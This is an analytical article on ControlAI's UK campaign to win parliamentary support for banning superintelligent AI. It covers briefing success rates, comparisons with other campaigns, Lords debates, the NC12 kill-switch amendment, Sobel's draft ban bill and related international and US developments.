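She expected to need different approaches for Labour and the Conservatives, but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. Someone with a computing degree, experience of environmental policy or a child working in technology would ask different questions. She could also ask Labour members to keep their party's promise.

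Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has mentioned the next steps earlier. The easiest is to support the statement, which takes only a short email allowing ControlAI to put the MP's or peer's name and photograph on its website. Their support is then public, and opponents and journalists can ask about it later.

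García Martínez judges a meeting by whether it leads to actions, such as signing, sponsoring an event or introducing her to someone. She doesn't rely on friendliness, because parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. Before leaving, she tries to ask whether a colleague might be interested too. If she has trouble reaching that person, she asks the lawmaker for an introduction.

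### How often a briefing led to a signature

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of those she met had signed. A year later lgonza and the co-author put the rate at about 48.5 per cent. Their figure excludes lawmakers who supported the campaign before their meeting, including those who signed by email or in person just before it began. They used information from ControlAI's staff, who were also able to comment on the draft.

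The newer figure of 48.5 per cent is lower than the 78 per cent obtained by dividing 125 signatures by just over 160 meetings, because some parliamentarians signed without being won over at a briefing. At 48.5 per cent, 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatures, leaving 47 that came some other way. That last number may be higher, since some meetings were follow-ups or included only staff. If the rate applies to the 126 parliamentarians García Martínez had briefed in person by February 2026, the briefings produced about 61 signatures and the other 64 came some other way.

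Between 38 and 51 per cent of the supporters therefore signed without being persuaded by a briefing. Lgonza and the co-author attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents alone. The remaining several dozen lawmakers may have responded to ControlAI's own emails, the news or colleagues who had signed.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two also suggests that later briefings went much better than early ones, because the newer figure covers the whole campaign. If about 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, more than 60 per cent of those briefed later would have had to sign to bring the average up to 48.5 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from lawmakers who were briefed early but signed months later, or from a change in how ControlAI counted.

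Both rates leave out the lawmakers who ignored the emails or declined to meet, so neither predicts how Parliament as a whole would respond. ControlAI has not said how many there were.

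## How signatures were meant to lead to a ban, and what happened

ControlAI published its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, in March 2025, when it had just over 20 supporters in the UK. In it, ControlAI invites anyone who shares its aim to design policies against superintelligence, inform everyone involved in democratic decisions, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI calls the plan "simple, obvious even", and says nobody had genuinely tried it, which it considers a massive failure of civic engagement.

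Andrea Miotti's impact report for 2025 explains more fully how this would lead to a ban. Lawmakers would learn about the risk, say publicly that they took it seriously, and persuade their colleagues. Once enough of them agreed, they would pass a national ban. Countries with bans would form a coalition, negotiate a treaty and enforce it. Miotti thinks this needs a critical mass of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. By December 2026 the campaign had got as far as a bill in the House of Commons, which the government refused to support.

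### Knowing about the risk and saying so

García Martínez wanted the risk to become "common knowledge" in Parliament. Even if many lawmakers worry privately, each may think they are the only one. When they sign a public statement, their colleagues can see that they understand the issue and care about it.

Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 show how much some peers had absorbed of ControlAI's arguments. In the first, on 8 January, Baroness Foster explained that developers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted an estimate that researchers understand 3 per cent of how these systems work. ControlAI uses both points in its briefings. Baroness Ritchie credited the group's advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight (Hansard, 2026). Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech.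 But Baroness Bennett said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and talked mostly about power cuts and undersea cables.

But the government already knew about the risk. Rishi Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in 2023. In December 2025 a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Ministers could describe the danger and still prefer a different policy, so ignorance can't be the main reason they did not act. Miotti would probably answer that they lacked "genuine understanding and conviction", which he considers necessary before countries will accept the drawbacks. That may be true, but it is hard to test, since any refusal to act can count as a lack of conviction.

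By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had supported the statement. Lgonza and the co-author report that 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 46 of the supporters were therefore MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons. The 32 devolved members have no vote on a UK-wide ban.

### How fast support spread

ControlAI expected lawmakers to start recruiting each other once enough of them had signed. García Martínez says this happened. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as she and her colleagues kept giving briefings. After that, each new supporter took less effort, because existing supporters made introductions and MPs saw that colleagues they trusted had joined. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was "spreading faster and faster".

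The dated counts support only part of this account:

| Date | Supporters | Average gain per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | 16 | About 5, counting from November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Over 100 | About 8 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 or 6 |

Support grew faster during 2025, but the monthly gain then fell back to roughly where it had started, and it may have fallen further after May. ControlAI's home page still gave the total as more than 125 in August, and Sobel used the same figure in an article he wrote after Andy Burnham's new government took office. It could be a rounded number that nobody had updated, but it doesn't suggest that growth was accelerating.

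The most receptive lawmakers may have signed by the end of 2025, leaving ControlAI with those who were harder to persuade. Its staff were also starting to ask existing supporters for more than a signature. García Martínez's claim was about the message, not the number of names, and some evidence supports it. She says that MPs were calling for a prohibition in debates and articles, and that people ControlAI had never contacted were getting involved. Excluding ministers, 20 peers spoke in the two January debates, only two of them in both.

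It is harder to tell how much of this came from lawmakers persuading each other. García Martínez acknowledges two outside causes. AI had become visibly more capable, and sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate. Both would have made her job easier even if no supporter had spoken to a colleague.

### Eight other campaigns

Lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety. They looked at how quickly each one recruited, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. Two of the eight, run by Greenpeace and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, collected pledges from voters and local councillors, so their totals aren't comparable. The monthly averages below come from dividing the reported totals by the time each campaign took:

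| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Parliamentary staff | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 1.4 |
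| Results UK (a citizens' lobby) | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 0.7 |

ControlAI did well for a team of three with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. Friends of the Earth won MPs' support faster with The Big Ask, but it had well over 100 staff in total and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. The averages are unfair to the oldest organisations, which also did other work during their 40 years.

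The People's Pledge recruited MPs faster than ControlAI did, at about seven a month compared with three. All 87 of its supporters were MPs. But it had help that ControlAI lacked: Boris Johnson signed within ten days, much of the press was sympathetic, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum.

Lgonza and the co-author disclosed ties to ControlAI, which give them a stake in the result. They also concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That is a much bigger claim than that ControlAI recruits quickly, since fast recruitment is little evidence of whether a law will follow.

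The Big Ask is a better guide to that. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. By then 64 per cent of MPs had signed the motion. ControlAI had the support of 7 per cent of MPs and no government bill 18 months after it began its systematic briefings.

Lgonza and the co-author counted the meetings about AI that ministers disclosed between October 2024 and December 2025. The AI industry and its allies had at least 530, and ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, the industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all the non-industry groups combined.

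This does not prove that the companies got their way, since ministers are supposed to meet the businesses their policies affect. ControlAI had also focused on backbenchers, and its meeting with the prime minister's office might not appear in ministers' records. But backbenchers can rarely pass a law that ministers oppose.

### From regulation to prohibition

The campaign statement asked only for binding regulation, but by late 2025 some of its supporters were calling for a prohibition. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, Sobel (December 2025) connected the two requests by arguing that the government could keep its promise with a bill that made the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He suggested the AI Security Institute as the regulator.

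In the debate on 8 January, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and promote an international ban. Replying for the government, Lord Leong said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Under this approach the medicines regulator, for example, deals with AI in healthcare. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether that gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had many layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

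Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support. Several peers who took the risk seriously doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and might obstruct anyone who tried. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a consultation on whether the law should require companies to submit their models for testing (Hansard, 2026).

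Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried that Britain would restrict itself while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. He argued that superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon. That is doubtful while the most capable models need enormous data centres, though it could become true as methods improve. His objection also applies better to a ban that Britain adopts alone than to the international moratorium Hunt had asked for.

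Hunt had tried to answer the pessimists in advance. Countries agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons during the Cold War, he said, and almost all have ratified the ban on chemical weapons. He also cited the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. He said that every country had signed it within two years, but in fact the last countries did not ratify it until 2009.

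Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not agree to propose a moratorium. She said she could not speculate about legislation, and that Britain's security depended partly on being competitive in AI.

### An emergency switch

In March 2026 Sobel proposed a narrower measure that he had worked on with ControlAI. His amendment, NC12, to a cyber security bill would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also have required a report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* said this could be the first time a law defined superintelligence. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives.

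NC12 would not have banned anything. It may not even have covered the case ControlAI fears most, in which developers lose control of a system before releasing it. Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* required the emergency to involve AI already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services.

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Speaker's office had grouped NC12 with more than a dozen other new clauses on subjects from food supply to elections. MPs voted on three amendments, not including NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

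### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the ban itself, which ControlAI had drafted with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition avoids the need to measure whether a machine is more intelligent than humanity.

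It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally or through reckless disregard of the risk. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of its models. The draft would also ban AI research in which AI systems choose their own objectives or methods without a person approving each main stage.

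The draft could affect much of the work on advanced AI, although ControlAI has called its approach "surgical". Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in several dangerous skills, including hacking and manipulating people. If a model did improve at one of them, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer had acted unreasonably. But a general-purpose model can get better at hacking because it has got better at programming, so the rules could affect a company that isn't trying to build superintelligence.

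On the day Sobel presented the bill, the government declined to back it but said it was exploring more targeted action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). When peers asked about AI laws in July, a minister had mentioned a different bill, a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

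Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Fifteen of the signatories were former ministers, and another, Robin Butler, had been head of the civil service. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government still thought the bill was the wrong approach.

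The letter is the best evidence that ControlAI's supporters were willing to go beyond the original statement. If all the signatories came from the 93 Westminster lawmakers who had backed the campaign by May, about three quarters of that group had publicly asked for a ban. Some signatories may have been new supporters, in which case the share was lower and the coalition had grown.

MPs were due to give the bill its second reading, the first debate on its principle, on 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which guarantees a backbencher a short speech but no further time. Bills like this are taken after others on a few Fridays a year, and if there is no time for a debate, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". A bill that passes second reading still needs detailed scrutiny in the Commons and approval by the Lords. When Sobel introduced his bill, Pinsent Masons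 noted that private members' bills very rarely become law. His had not become law by early December.

### A British ban and a world treaty

Most of the leading developers are outside Britain, so Sobel's bill would have little direct effect on them. Under ControlAI's draft, work done wholly outside the UK is not an offence. The law could cover Google DeepMind's researchers in London, because it applies if a substantial part of the work happens in Britain. An American company could still develop the same system at home. Britain could forbid the company to operate it in the UK, but an AI able to overpower a government might be just as dangerous in an American data centre.

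ControlAI doesn't claim that a British ban would be enough. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". The draft would oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The treaty should include ways to induce other countries to join. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a national ban is pointless, since some country has to start, and Britain could more easily ask others to give up superintelligence if it had already done so. But the plan depends on other countries agreeing, and Britain can open negotiations without passing a ban first.

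On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham had indicated these international principles should come before a British AI bill. ControlAI had planned for national laws to come first and create the pressure for a treaty.

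The September letter had asked him to use the same G20 presidency to seek a ban, which is a much stronger request than a set of principles. He had other reasons to act. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were by then all calling for more government oversight of AI.

By March 2026 ControlAI had also briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. With one staff member each in Canada and Germany, it had briefed over 100 lawmakers in those two countries. A US ban would matter far more than a British one, because it would cover most of the leading companies. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had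 written safety rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Cappelletti thought it had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump was resisting even the milder oversight that the companies' leaders wanted.
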